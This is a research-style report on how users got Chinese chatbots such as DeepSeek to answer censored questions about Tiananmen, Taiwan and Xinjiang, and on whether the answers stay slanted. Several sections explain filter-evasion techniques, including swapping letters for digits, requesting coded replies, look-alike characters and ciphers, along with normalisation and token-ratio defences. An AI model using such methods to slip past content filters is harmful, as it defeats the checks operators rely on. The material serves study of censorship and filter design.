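# Getting past keyword filters and refusals in language models, and what happens to the underlying bias

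## How do a filter, a refusal and a slanted answer differ?

Chatbots block or refuse some questions, but users have found ways to get an answer anyway. They alter the spelling of sensitive words, ask for the reply in code, or put the question inside a story. In this report, a bypass is any way of getting an answer to a blocked or refused question, whether or not that answer still leans toward one side. Most of the research on whether it does lean concerns models from Chinese companies, and questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the status of Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

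The best-known case dates from January 2025. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, and within a week its app topped the download chart in Apple's App Store. People outside China soon asked it about "Tank Man", the unidentified man who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing the day after the army crushed the 1989 protests. The chatbot replied that the subject was beyond its scope and suggested another topic. The Daily Dot (2025) reported that a Reddit user then asked again, telling the chatbot to replace some letters with special characters, such as 4 for A, and it answered in that format. This kind of bypass is called encoding, which means writing text in an altered form so that a filter does not match it.

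Hombert (2025) got a similar result in *Making DeepSeek Speak About Tiananmen*. Swapping the vowels for digits produced a paragraph that, once decoded, described a protest for political reform and free speech, a military crackdown and "the deaths of hundreds or possibly thousands of civilians". In Tom's Guide's *I just outsmarted DeepSeek’s censorship*, the tester asked why people compare Xi Jinping to Winnie the Pooh and got no answer, even after requesting a coded reply. The full answer came through when "the president" replaced Xi's name. That looks more like software scanning for listed words than a model unwilling to discuss the comparison. However, these are single attempts, and people mostly post the ones that work.

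PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) describes a tester asking DeepSeek's app which famous picture shows a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. The app named the photograph, gave its date as 5 June 1989, reached the word "Tiananmen", and then replaced the text on screen with an apology. The model evidently had the facts and had begun to state them.

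### The model and the service around it

A language model is a program that splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Answers therefore appear on screen bit by bit, and a user can sometimes read half of one before it disappears.

Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and so absorbs facts along with the wording and viewpoints of whoever wrote them. In post-training, the developer shapes how it answers, first by training it on examples of instructions properly followed, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred replies. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*,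 describe reinforcement learning as aligning the model with its creators' security and content preferences, including when to refuse. Everything the model learns in either stage is stored in its parameters, or weights, the large set of numbers that determines its output.

Most people use a hosted service, where they type into an app or website and the company's computers run the model, so they never handle the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a hidden procedure behind such an interface, which may process the text before it reaches the model and again after it leaves. A keyword filter is part of this procedure. It is software outside the model that blocks questions or answers containing listed words or phrases.

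An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and edit without the developer's service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives DeepSeek R1 as an example, and distinguishes open-weight from open source because developers of open-weight models generally keep the training code and data to themselves. An outsider can therefore run the model but cannot look up which training texts led it to describe 1989 in a particular way.

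A downloaded model lacks the company's filter but keeps whatever training put into its weights. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between restrictions in the provider's software, which affect only that provider's service, and restrictions in the weights, which are present in every copy. Early reports seem to conflict on how much running a downloaded model changes the answers in practice. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, ran a small version of R1 on a laptop and got answers about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs that the online app had typed out and then deleted. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), which summarises an East Asia Forum article, reports that the censorship persists when people run DeepSeek's open-weight models privately.

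Both can be true. The laptop version was a different model, rather than R1 with its filter removed. DeepSeek had made its small versions by training other companies' models, Qwen and Llama, to reproduce R1's knowledge, so Meyer had changed the model as well as the setting. That version still would not answer when asked whether Xi Jinping had done any bad things, though it readily answered the same question about Donald Trump. The Trump question is a matched control question, meaning one of the same form about another country or event. It rules out the explanation that the model avoids criticising politicians in general.

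### Four replies to one question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?" Li (2025) recounts in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* that student-led protesters had been calling for political reform for weeks when the army sent in troops and tanks, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands. The chatbot can fall short of that answer in at least four ways. The sample replies here are fictitious.

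- The service blocks the question: "Sorry, I can't discuss this. Shall we try another topic?" Software outside the model supplied the sentence. The model may have written a whole answer that the software then deleted, or it may never have received the question.
- The model refuses: "I am unable to answer questions about this event." The model generated these words itself, because post-training made them a likely reply.
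- The model deflects: "Beijing has a long and rich history. For historical matters, please consult official publications." The reply neither declines the question nor answers it.
- The model answers with a slant: "In June 1989 the government took firm measures to end a period of turmoil, and the country has enjoyed stability since." The reader gets a date and an outcome and does not learn that anyone died.

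A user often cannot tell a block from a refusal. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues intercepted the traffic between the browser and five Chinese chatbot services. DeepSeek showed no on-screen warning when it blocked an input, so the researchers could distinguish a block from a trained refusal only by examining the traffic. When they asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, in simplified and in traditional Chinese, four of the five services (DeepSeek, Qwen, Doubao and Kimi) blocked the question before any answer began, so we cannot tell from those tests what the four models would have said.

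Another difficulty is that researchers may fail to count deflections. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This method agreed with human and model judgements more than 90% of the time on their data, but it would miss a polite paragraph about official publications, which contains no such phrase. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives examples of Chinese models changing the subject or leaving information out, and uses another language model as the judge because phrase matching misses these replies. The problem may be worse in Chinese. Liu and colleagues found that when models did not comply with a political request, they refused less and deflected more if the request was in Chinese. Counting only refusals would therefore make the models look more forthcoming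 in Chinese than they are.

Slant is the hardest of the four to establish because it means a consistent tilt toward one side in the facts chosen, the words used or the claims made, and one reply cannot show consistency. Pan and Xu quote a Chinese model that, when asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall (the state system that blocks foreign websites) and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". That omission favours the government. Another model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. This false answer keeps a dissident out of view, but models also invent things about people who rarely appear in their training text. A pattern of such errors about dissidents, but not about equally obscure chemists, would be stronger evidence of slant.

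### Getting an answer and getting a fair one

Filters and refusals determine whether an answer appears, while slant concerns its content. The presence of a block therefore doesn't show whether the model would give an accurate or a slanted answer without it.

Li's test of DeepSeek, from the end of January 2025, includes a question that got a slanted answer in Chinese and triggered a filter in English. Asked in Chinese about the "reeducation camps" in Xinjiang, the chatbot called them "vocational education and training centers established to maintain stability", and that answer stayed on the screen. Asked in English, it wrote 677 words that included "mass detention" and "forced assimilation", and the service deleted them two seconds later. Switching off the deletion would have let the English reader see a critical account, but it would not have changed the Chinese answer.

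The same test showed slant on a topic with hardly anything to block. In Chinese, DeepSeek's travel tips for Taiwan began with the statement that the island is an inseparable part of China, while the English version was a 600-word guide to sights, customs and transport.

When a model has been trained to refuse, there is usually no deleted draft to recover. Post-training may have taught the model only to refuse a subject, leaving its knowledge intact, or it may also have taught it an approved account. Finding out which requires getting the model to answer, but the bypass itself can influence the answer. The Daily Dot describes a hacker who got DeepSeek to call Taiwan an independent country, in a reply that began with a promise to "vaporize the propaganda". That language probably came largely from the hacker's instructions, so it would be rash to treat the reply as the model's real opinion.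 Li used a milder method, replacing "Xi Jinping" with "China" in blocked questions. This sometimes produced an answer, though Li still found its objectivity questionable.

The available measurements also suggest that refusal and inaccuracy can vary separately. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models and scored refusals separately from answers that were completely inaccurate. With prompts in Chinese, two Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, had the same rate of complete inaccuracy, about 8%, although BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions and ChatGLM 10%. DeepSeek refused about 36% and had the highest inaccuracy rate, around 22%. These rates are hard to compare because a model that refuses most questions has fewer chances to get one wrong. If the 8% is a share of all BaiChuan's responses, including refusals, then roughly a fifth of the answers it did give were completely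 inaccurate. In that case, a lower refusal rate would expose more bad answers.

Inaccuracy is only a rough measure of slant, and some evaluators try to score slant directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, checks what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model's answers align with. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the figure was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. NIST calls this score "censorship", a word other researchers use for refusals, so comparing the two sets of numbers can easily mislead readers.

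More recent results again combine these outcomes. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and published the results in September 2026. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the models gave balanced answers between 17% and 41% of the time. In the remaining cases they repeated official doctrine, deflected or refused. A bypass that eliminated the refusals might not change the answers that repeat doctrine.

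American models can also give slanted answers without refusing the question. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports on a study in *Nature* that put the same political questions to American models in Chinese and in English. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. These figures give the direction of the difference, but not its size or which answer was closer to the truth.

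### The rules behind most of the evidence

Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must follow the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and exclude content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. If their services can influence public opinion or mobilise people, they must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and correct the model through further training.

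The duty to correct therefore applies to the model's weights as well as the software around them. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia. The rules do not include an approved account of June 1989. A company could presumably comply by deleting the answer, training the model to refuse, or training it to give the official version, and may well do all three at once.

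It is less certain how much of the models' behaviour the rules explain. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate in Pan and Xu's study, was a version from before the rules took effect, and the gap between Chinese and other models was smaller on less sensitive questions. Both findings are consistent with regulation as a cause. But ChatGLM also came out of a university, which may explain why it refused less, and Pan and Xu say their comparison does not establish a causal link.

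## Where do chatbot services block questions and answers?

A company that runs a chatbot can stop a sensitive exchange at several points between the user's question and the displayed reply. Ablove and colleagues asked five Chinese services "Who is the leader of China?" and recorded what happened to the question.

The browser first sends the question to the company's server, where a filter may reject it before it reaches the model. If the question gets through, the service may turn it into search terms, search the web, and pass the results to the model. The model generates its reply token by token, and the server sends the pieces to the browser as they become available, while another filter checks the growing text. The browser normally displays whatever arrives, but the server can also make it remove the text and show an error message.

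Qwen's service accepted the question but blocked the answer. The model replied that Xi Jinping is China's leader and president, and the reply reached the browser, but the user ended up with a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content". The reply didn't criticize Xi, so his name alone probably triggered the block.

### Why an answer appears and then vanishes

A filter can check the whole question before the model responds, but it can't check the whole answer until the model has finished writing it. If the company held back every answer until it had been checked, users would wait longer, even for answers with nothing sensitive in them. The services in the study sent text as the model produced it, and sometimes had to remove text they had already sent.

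If the sensitive phrase comes in the final paragraph, the user may have read everything before it by the time the filter acts. The filter also has to join pieces of text before it can check them, and while it does so the text is already on its way to the screen. In Kimi's traffic, the word "Opium" arrived as "Op" and "ium", and a program that checked each piece separately would have matched neither.

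When a model displays its reasoning before it answers, the user can read even more before a block. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a case from 17 November 2026, when testers asked DeepSeek in Spanish about the removal of feminist content and users from Weibo and similar Chinese sites. They saved the screen a few seconds later. By then DeepSeek had found 29 search results, opened five pages and begun to summarise them, noting that China's internet regulator targets the promotion of "extreme feminism" in its clean-up campaigns. When the testers looked again, all of this had been replaced by a stock line suggesting a different topic.

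According to AIthropology Lab, the deleted information was accurate. The testers asked nine models six questions on a single night and saw text disappear twice. That is too little data to estimate how often it happens, but enough to show that DeepSeek was still deleting text in late 2026.

### Five services in March 2025

The most detailed measurements are older, collected between 9 and 16 March 2025. Ablove and colleagues presented them in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 queries and put each into English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They submitted all 240 versions to each service five times with web search on, using a new chat each time so that earlier questions could not affect the result.

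Comparing the intercepted traffic with what appeared on screen showed whether the service had blocked the question immediately, stopped after a search, or withdrawn an answer the model had begun. The table shows how many of the 80 queries in each language each service blocked in at least one of the five tests.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | All 240 | Where most blocks occurred |
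|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Answer (79%) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Answer (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Question (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Question (89%) |

The researchers chose the queries to provoke blocking, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The services still differed widely, even though all five companies are subject to the same Chinese rules. Baidu-Chat blocked more than three quarters of the queries and Doubao about 6%. The lower rate doesn't show that Doubao is more candid, because its model could have deflected or given the official version of events, and neither would count as a block.

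If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input stage once, it did so in all five tests. Qwen, for example, blocked 33 questions this way, for a total of 165 blocks. One would expect this consistency from a keyword filter, since the text of the question was the same each time. Baidu-Chat blocked only one question at this stage, before starting its search.

Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked exactly the same questions in the two Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. In English, Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, but it usually answered both fully in Chinese. A user who got an answer by switching language might conclude that the model was more open in that language, when the only difference was what the filter matched.

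The filters also covered some well-known euphemisms. "May 35th" refers to 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen crackdown. Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi all blocked a question about what it means, whether the question was in simplified or traditional Chinese.

**Searches.** Baidu-Chat stopped 38 times after announcing what it would search for but before sending any results. Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek could also stop after the results arrived but before the model's answer began. Kimi did this 121 times, nearly a third of all its blocks.

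It isn't clear what triggered these later blocks. Some of the search results came from websites that are inaccessible in mainland China, such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, but the services did not block especially often at the search stage when these sites appeared. However, DeepSeek tended to block the answer that followed. It blocked 28 of the 33 exchanges in which its search returned a Wikipedia page, 27 of them after the model had started to reply. Qwen blocked only 9% of such exchanges.

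DeepSeek answered 22% of the time when it completed a search and 88% of the time when it skipped one, possibly because the retrieved pages put sensitive words into its answers. But DeepSeek rarely searched, and it may have done so mainly for the more sensitive questions, in which case the searches would not have caused the lower answer rate. Baidu-Chat, by contrast, answered 65% of the time after a completed search and 2% of the time when it dropped the search partway.

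**Answers.** Output blocking was much less consistent. In the study, there were 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a query at least once, but it blocked the answer in all five tests in only 29 of them, about 8%. A model words its reply differently each time, so the phrase that triggers the filter may appear in one version and not in the next. Blocking was more consistent when almost any correct answer contains the sensitive words, such as the name of China's leader.

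Some reported bypasses may therefore be due to chance. Suppose a chatbot's answer vanishes, the user asks again with altered spelling, and this time the answer stays. The spelling may have worked, or the second answer may have been worded in a way that would have passed anyway. To tell these apart, someone would need to repeat both the original question and the altered one several times. Chance is a less likely explanation when the service rejected the question itself, because those blocks hardly ever varied.

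### How much blocked text still arrived

All five services sent part or all of an answer to the user's machine before blocking it. Baidu-Chat's server sent the complete text, but the browser displayed only a fragment, sometimes just a word or two. At DeepSeek and Qwen, answers the filter cut short were on average nearly as long as ordinary ones, so almost the whole reply had usually arrived. Kimi tended to cut answers off earlier. Doubao blocked too few answers for a comparison.

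Search results leaked in the same way. When a service blocked an exchange after searching, it had already sent the full list of links, which averaged 27 per query at Kimi and 18 at DeepSeek.

The blocked answers are valuable evidence because the model wrote them in reply to a plain question, without being asked to play a rebel or write in code. The request therefore could not have pushed it toward a more critical answer. Ablove and colleagues' comparison shows how much text the services withheld, but they did not score that text for slant.

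The study counted 57 refusals from the models themselves, each consisting of a stock sentence such as "I can't answer this question". Filters on Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek alone produced 1,118 blocks, so filters were responsible for far more missing answers on these websites than trained refusals were. The gap might narrow without the filters, since some of the blocked questions never reached a model that could have refused them.

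### The same model by another route

Sending identical requests to the same model through different providers can show what a filter contributes. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, did this more or less by accident while testing how well 20 models could answer questions about company annual reports. Moonshot's own API, the interface other programs use to access its models, rejected 20 requests to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". All 20 were answered when a third-party service forwarded them to Moonshot's systems. The model was the same, so the block must have depended on the route the requests took.

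None of the questions was political. Eight were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and two were about Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Text in the extracts supplied with the questions apparently triggered the blocks. Six more questions were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. DeepSeek's API likewise blocked the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai for all three DeepSeek models tested. Spörer calls these blocks refusals. They were rare, ending 18 of 23,736 attempts with Chinese companies' models in the final data.

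Switching to a different provider does not always avoid the filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, used Qwen3 Max through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. It reports that sensitive prompts still produced errors, and attributes them to filtering before the prompts reached the model. The errors carried the same general status code that Qwen's website had used for blocked questions in March 2025. Spörer also used Qwen3 Max through OpenRouter and had no questions blocked, but those questions were about finance, so the two results may not conflict.

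A downloaded model runs without the provider. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied how DeepSeek R1 behaves when run this way. They collected questions on subjects censored in China, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, and discarded any that at least one of three comparison models flagged as unsafe. From the rest, they kept about 10,030 prompts that R1, without its usual written reasoning, either refused or answered with a stock reply favourable to China.

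R1 gave the stock reply to 97.3% of these prompts and refused only 2.7%. When asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it left its reasoning blank and said that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times". The researchers had already removed every prompt that R1 answered normally, so the 97.3% doesn't show how often it gives the stock reply to political questions in general. The figure does suggest that when the downloaded model avoids a subject, it recites an official position far more often than it refuses to answer. Running R1 at home would stop such a reply from disappearing, but the reply would still be slanted.

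One of the few refusals from a downloaded copy of R1, reported by Naseh and colleagues, includes the sentence "I am an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". Ablove's team saw the same sentence 36 times on DeepSeek's website, which was running a different model, V3. The website's filter could not have affected a downloaded copy, so the sentence most likely comes from training. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies building products on DeepSeek's weights can pass such restrictions on to customers who don't know about them.

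A model's answers can also vary between attempts when no filter intervenes. When Ablove's team asked Qwen in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, China's former foreign minister, was dismissed, one of the five answers denied that he had been dismissed and called the change a normal rotation of officials. The other four mentioned the reports of an extramarital affair. All five came from the same hosted service, and the filter blocked none of them.

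Comparing one answer from an app with one from a downloaded copy is a risky way to measure the app's filter, because the answers may also differ for other reasons. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* found that two early Chinese models, Qianwen and Baichuan, answered differently on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, than on platforms aimed at users in China. But they also sometimes changed position when asked the same thing twice in the same language. The app may also add web results that the local copy lacks, and it may run a newer or larger version of the model.

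Outsiders can't make the comparison for a model whose weights are not public, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes in a discussion of R1.

### Have the blocks moved since 2025?

Ablove and colleagues ran tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 and found no differences in how the services blocked. The date of a test may matter more than its location. All five services had changed since January of that year, so the counts in the table could be well out of date for any of them.

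The 2026 evidence covers individual services and was not designed to update those counts, but it does include examples of the same basic methods. Moonshot and DeepSeek returned errors before an answer, and DeepSeek also displayed text and then withdrew it. Restrictions in the weights remain too. In October 2026, the company Interpretic AI measured censorship in the answers that Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open-weight model, gave to political questions in Chinese. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that nobody else had replicated the result by 1 November, and that Interpretic AI publishes a modified version of the model, which gives it an interest in finding that the original is censored.

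## Why does altered spelling get past a keyword filter?

The simplest keyword filter compares text with its list one character at a time. A computer stores "a" as the number 97 and "4" as 52, so the filter treats them as different characters. If the list contains "tank man", the filter converts the user's question to lower case and searches it for those eight characters, including the space, in that order. "Who was Tank Man?" contains them, so the filter blocks it. "Who was T4nk M4n?" becomes "who was t4nk m4n?", which differs from the listed phrase at the second and seventh characters. The filter blocks only exact matches, so this question goes through.

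The company can restore the match by changing every 4 to "a" before the comparison. But that also turns "June 4" into "June a", so a filter that blocks the date would miss it. The filter has to check both the original text and the converted version. The company also has to guess which convention the user followed. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses a table in which 3 stands for E, 8 for B, and 1 for either I or L. When Hombert got DeepSeek to answer in code, he used 8 for E, so a filter using that table would have converted his 8s to B's.

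Filters on Chinese chatbots seem to depend on listed words. Ablove and colleagues call the blocking methods on the five services they studied "traditional" and "dated". According to a summary of their study by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, every question blocked on arrival contained a combination of keywords that was enough to trigger the filter. Changing the wording of both the question and the answer got past the filters for all 41 questions blocked on arrival and all 197 whose answers had been blocked.

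Swapping letters for numbers is only one way to break a match. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, group it with several related techniques:

- Look-alike characters. The Cyrillic letter that looks like "a" has a different number from the Latin one, so a person sees no change but the filter finds no match.
- Split words, with spaces or punctuation between the letters.
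- Simple ciphers, such as moving every letter three places along the alphabet.
- Other scripts and languages, which help when the list covers only some of them.

In Chinese, a writer can also replace many characters with others that sound alike, or split them into their parts. For example, most readers will still recognise 加 ("add") when it is written as 力口.

Unlike the other techniques, changing language can also change what the model says, as it did when Li tested DeepSeek for the German broadcaster DW by asking about the Xinjiang camps. A 2025 study led by Ahmed, also summarised by Lantern, asked models questions in English and requested answers in Chinese. The answers were less slanted than when the questions were in simplified Chinese, but most models still showed some slant.

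### How the model still understands the question

A model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives common words their own token and breaks rare strings into short pieces. "Tank" is probably one token in most models, while "t4nk" may be two or three. The model therefore receives an unusual sequence, but its pretraining text included typing errors, forum slang and a lot of writing with numbers in place of letters, so it was trained on many sequences like this.

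Language models can keep most of their performance when words are split into unusual tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested three models on normally spelled text, so its results measure only the effect of the splitting. When every character was a separate token, Qwen-2.5 kept 90.8% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1 79.4% and OLMo-2 62.0%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that the effect also depends on the language.

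Ciphers give clearer evidence that the skill comes from training text. Moving letters two places along the alphabet is no harder in principle than moving them three, so a model that had learned the general procedure should manage both. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-4 decoded at least half of the test messages when the shift was 1, 3 or 13 places, and under 3% for every other shift. Those three shifts are the most common in internet text. According to *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), forum users use the 13-place shift to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, while tutorials on codes usually teach the other two.

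Models read Morse code much better than Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as a pattern of A's and B's, even though both expand text by about the same amount. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), Morse expanded a text to 6.9 times as many tokens. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) gives 7.9 times for Bacon's cipher. Both papers attribute the better performance on Morse to how often it appears in pretraining text.

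These results come from old models. A current model that writes out its reasoning can probably decode shifts it has rarely seen, because a shift cipher can be solved one letter at a time. This improvement hardly matters for the bypasses people used on DeepSeek, since replacing letters with numbers is among the most familiar codes on the internet.

### What a longer list costs

A company that tried to list every altered spelling would need 16,384 entries for "tank man" alone, if each of its seven letters could appear in four forms. A short, broad entry catches more spellings with less effort, but it also catches harmless text.

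Chinese platforms have run into this problem with the date of the Tiananmen crackdown, which people write as 64 for 4 June, often with 89 for the year. CNN (2015) reported in June that WeChat, China's main messaging app, was blocking money transfers if the amount contained "64" or "89". Even a transfer of 6.40 yuan, about a dollar, failed. The South China Morning Post confirmed the block but found that it applied only to "red envelopes", gifts of money that users can send publicly, and not to private transfers.

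Of the 10,000 amounts from 0.00 to 99.99 yuan, 299 contain 64 and 596 contain either 64 or 89, if the filter ignores the decimal point. If all amounts were equally common, a filter that blocked both numbers would stop about 6% of these payments, and almost none of them would have anything to do with 1989. A chatbot with "64" on its list would similarly reject an invoice for 64 chairs.

The rule may have become narrower later. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) carried a report that red envelopes of 89.64 and 64.89 yuan failed while other amounts went through. A rule that required all four digits would block almost no ordinary payments, but it would also miss 6.40. This is only a guess, because the journalists didn't publish a full list of the amounts they tried.

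Some other collateral damage was stranger. On 4 June 2012, the Shanghai stock index happened to fall by 64.89 points, matching the date of the Tiananmen crackdown, 4 June 1989. The BBC's *China bars stock index web search after Tiananmen match* reports that Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, blocked searches for "Shanghai Composite Index". According to the International Business Times, even a 2015 post by the People's Daily, the Communist Party's own newspaper, disappeared after it included the number 64.

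A filter can block fewer harmless messages by requiring a combination of words. For example, it could block "tank" only when "1989" appears in the same message, which would let through most questions about tanks. But a user could then get past the filter by misspelling either word.

### Coded questions and coded answers

A user can encode the question to hide words from the input filter, ask for an encoded answer to get past the output filter, or do both.

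In the best-known DeepSeek cases, the question was spelled normally. The Tank Man request that worked, as The Guardian quoted it, was the failed request with an instruction about swapping letters added at the end. Both versions contained "Tank Man" in ordinary letters, so an input filter looking for that phrase should have stopped both.

The most likely explanation is that the output filter missed the coded reply because the reply no longer contained the words the filter searched for. This is an inference, since none of these users saw DeepSeek's software. It fits what PetaPixel and Meyer saw in the same week, when DeepSeek's app started writing uncoded answers and then deleted them.

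In the Tom's Guide test, asking for a coded reply didn't help while the question still named Xi Jinping. This suggests an input filter instead, which would block the question before it reached the model.

Hombert also asked DeepSeek why it refuses to talk about Tiananmen. It replied in code that the reason was to avoid "censorship and potential legal consequences". This reply is poor evidence of how the refusals work, because a model has no access to the software that checks its output and could have drawn the explanation from news articles about Chinese censorship.

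Hombert expected DeepSeek to fix the trick soon, but the basic weakness was still there weeks after Hombert's article. Ablove and colleagues must have run their successful tests later, because they used questions that the services had blocked in March 2025.

### Can a filter undo the disguise?

The easiest defence is normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before the filter checks it. Much of the recent evidence comes from detectors of AI-written text, which have a different purpose from political filters but the same trouble with altered characters.

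The choice of conversion matters a lot. Unicode, the international standard that assigns numbers to characters, includes a common normalisation procedure called NFKC. It converts variants such as full-width letters to their standard forms but doesn't turn a Cyrillic look-alike into a Latin letter. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alike letters got past a detector 41% of the time, before and after NFKC. A table that mapped each look-alike to its Latin counterpart cut this to 2%.

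A bigger table can remove more substituted characters, but it can also alter more ordinary text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared Unicode's full list of confusable characters with a shorter, hand-picked one. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters and the short one 61.8%. But the full list also changed 15% of documents that nobody had tampered with, compared with 3% for the short one. It made four of nine detectors more likely to flag human writing as AI-generated, while the short list did this to none of them.

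*Baszta* (2026), a paper about a safety classifier for Polish, describes software that reverses several disguises at once. It converts look-alike characters, repairs odd spacing, collapses repeated letters and turns numbers back into letters, while leaving genuine numbers and web addresses alone. Altered text changed 8.7% of the classifier's verdicts without the software and 3.0% with it. For number-for-letter substitutions alone, the figure fell from 7.1% to 2.4%. According to the paper, the software's developers had made the alterations themselves, so a user who invented a new one might have more success.

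A company can also have a language model read each message and decide whether to block it. The model can often understand text that a word list misses, but this kind of filter is far from reliable. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on whether they could tell if Chinese messages were abusive, both in their original form and with altered characters. People identified 99% of the altered characters even without context.

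Altering the characters raised the rate at which the models missed abusive messages by 6.1 percentage points, and the rate at which they wrongly flagged acceptable ones by 4.7 points. They still judged correctly only about three quarters of the messages they had got right in the original text. Warning them that the text might contain disguised characters improved this by about a point. Wang and colleagues tested insults rather than political questions, so a political filter might have different error rates. They also advise against treating odd-looking text as harmful in itself, because people write in mixed scripts, dialect and playful typography for ordinary reasons.

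Zychlinski and Kainan's test looks for odd text without decoding it, by dividing the number of characters in a message by the number of tokens. In their example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character passage from a Martin Luther King speech into 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. After shifting each letter three places in the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token. They set the threshold for this tokenizer at 2.92 and flag anything below it.

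The test covered about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, using the tokenizers of four models. With thresholds ranging from 2.69 to 2.92, it distinguished plain from encoded text with 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy. However, the thresholds appear to have been chosen using the same prompts. If so, accuracy would be somewhat lower on new text.

The paper doesn't report false alarms separately, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Accuracy was identical for four of the five encodings, which suggests that nearly all the errors were false alarms. In that case, the test wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 1.2% of ordinary prompts, depending on the tokenizer. Even these low rates matter because encoded messages are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is encoded and the false alarm rate is 0.8%, the test will flag about eight ordinary prompts for every encoded one.

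The test also works poorly in Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text already has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan use a second tokenizer to recognise such text and set it aside, but they did not test encoded Chinese, which is a serious gap for the services discussed here. The test can also miss a single altered name in a long plain question, because the name barely changes the average. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking a few tokens at a time, which can detect encoded stretches as short as about three tokens.

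None of this would catch a plain question that asks for a coded answer, unless the company ran the same test on the model's output.

### A large filter in daily use

Laboratory tests use alterations that researchers chose in advance, whereas people on Roblox adapt to a live filter as they chat. Roblox is a gaming platform with about 144 million daily users, many of them children, and it replaces text classified as unsafe with hash marks. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded the public chat in four popular games and extracted about 2 million messages. The filter had masked at least part of 88,273 of them, about 4%.

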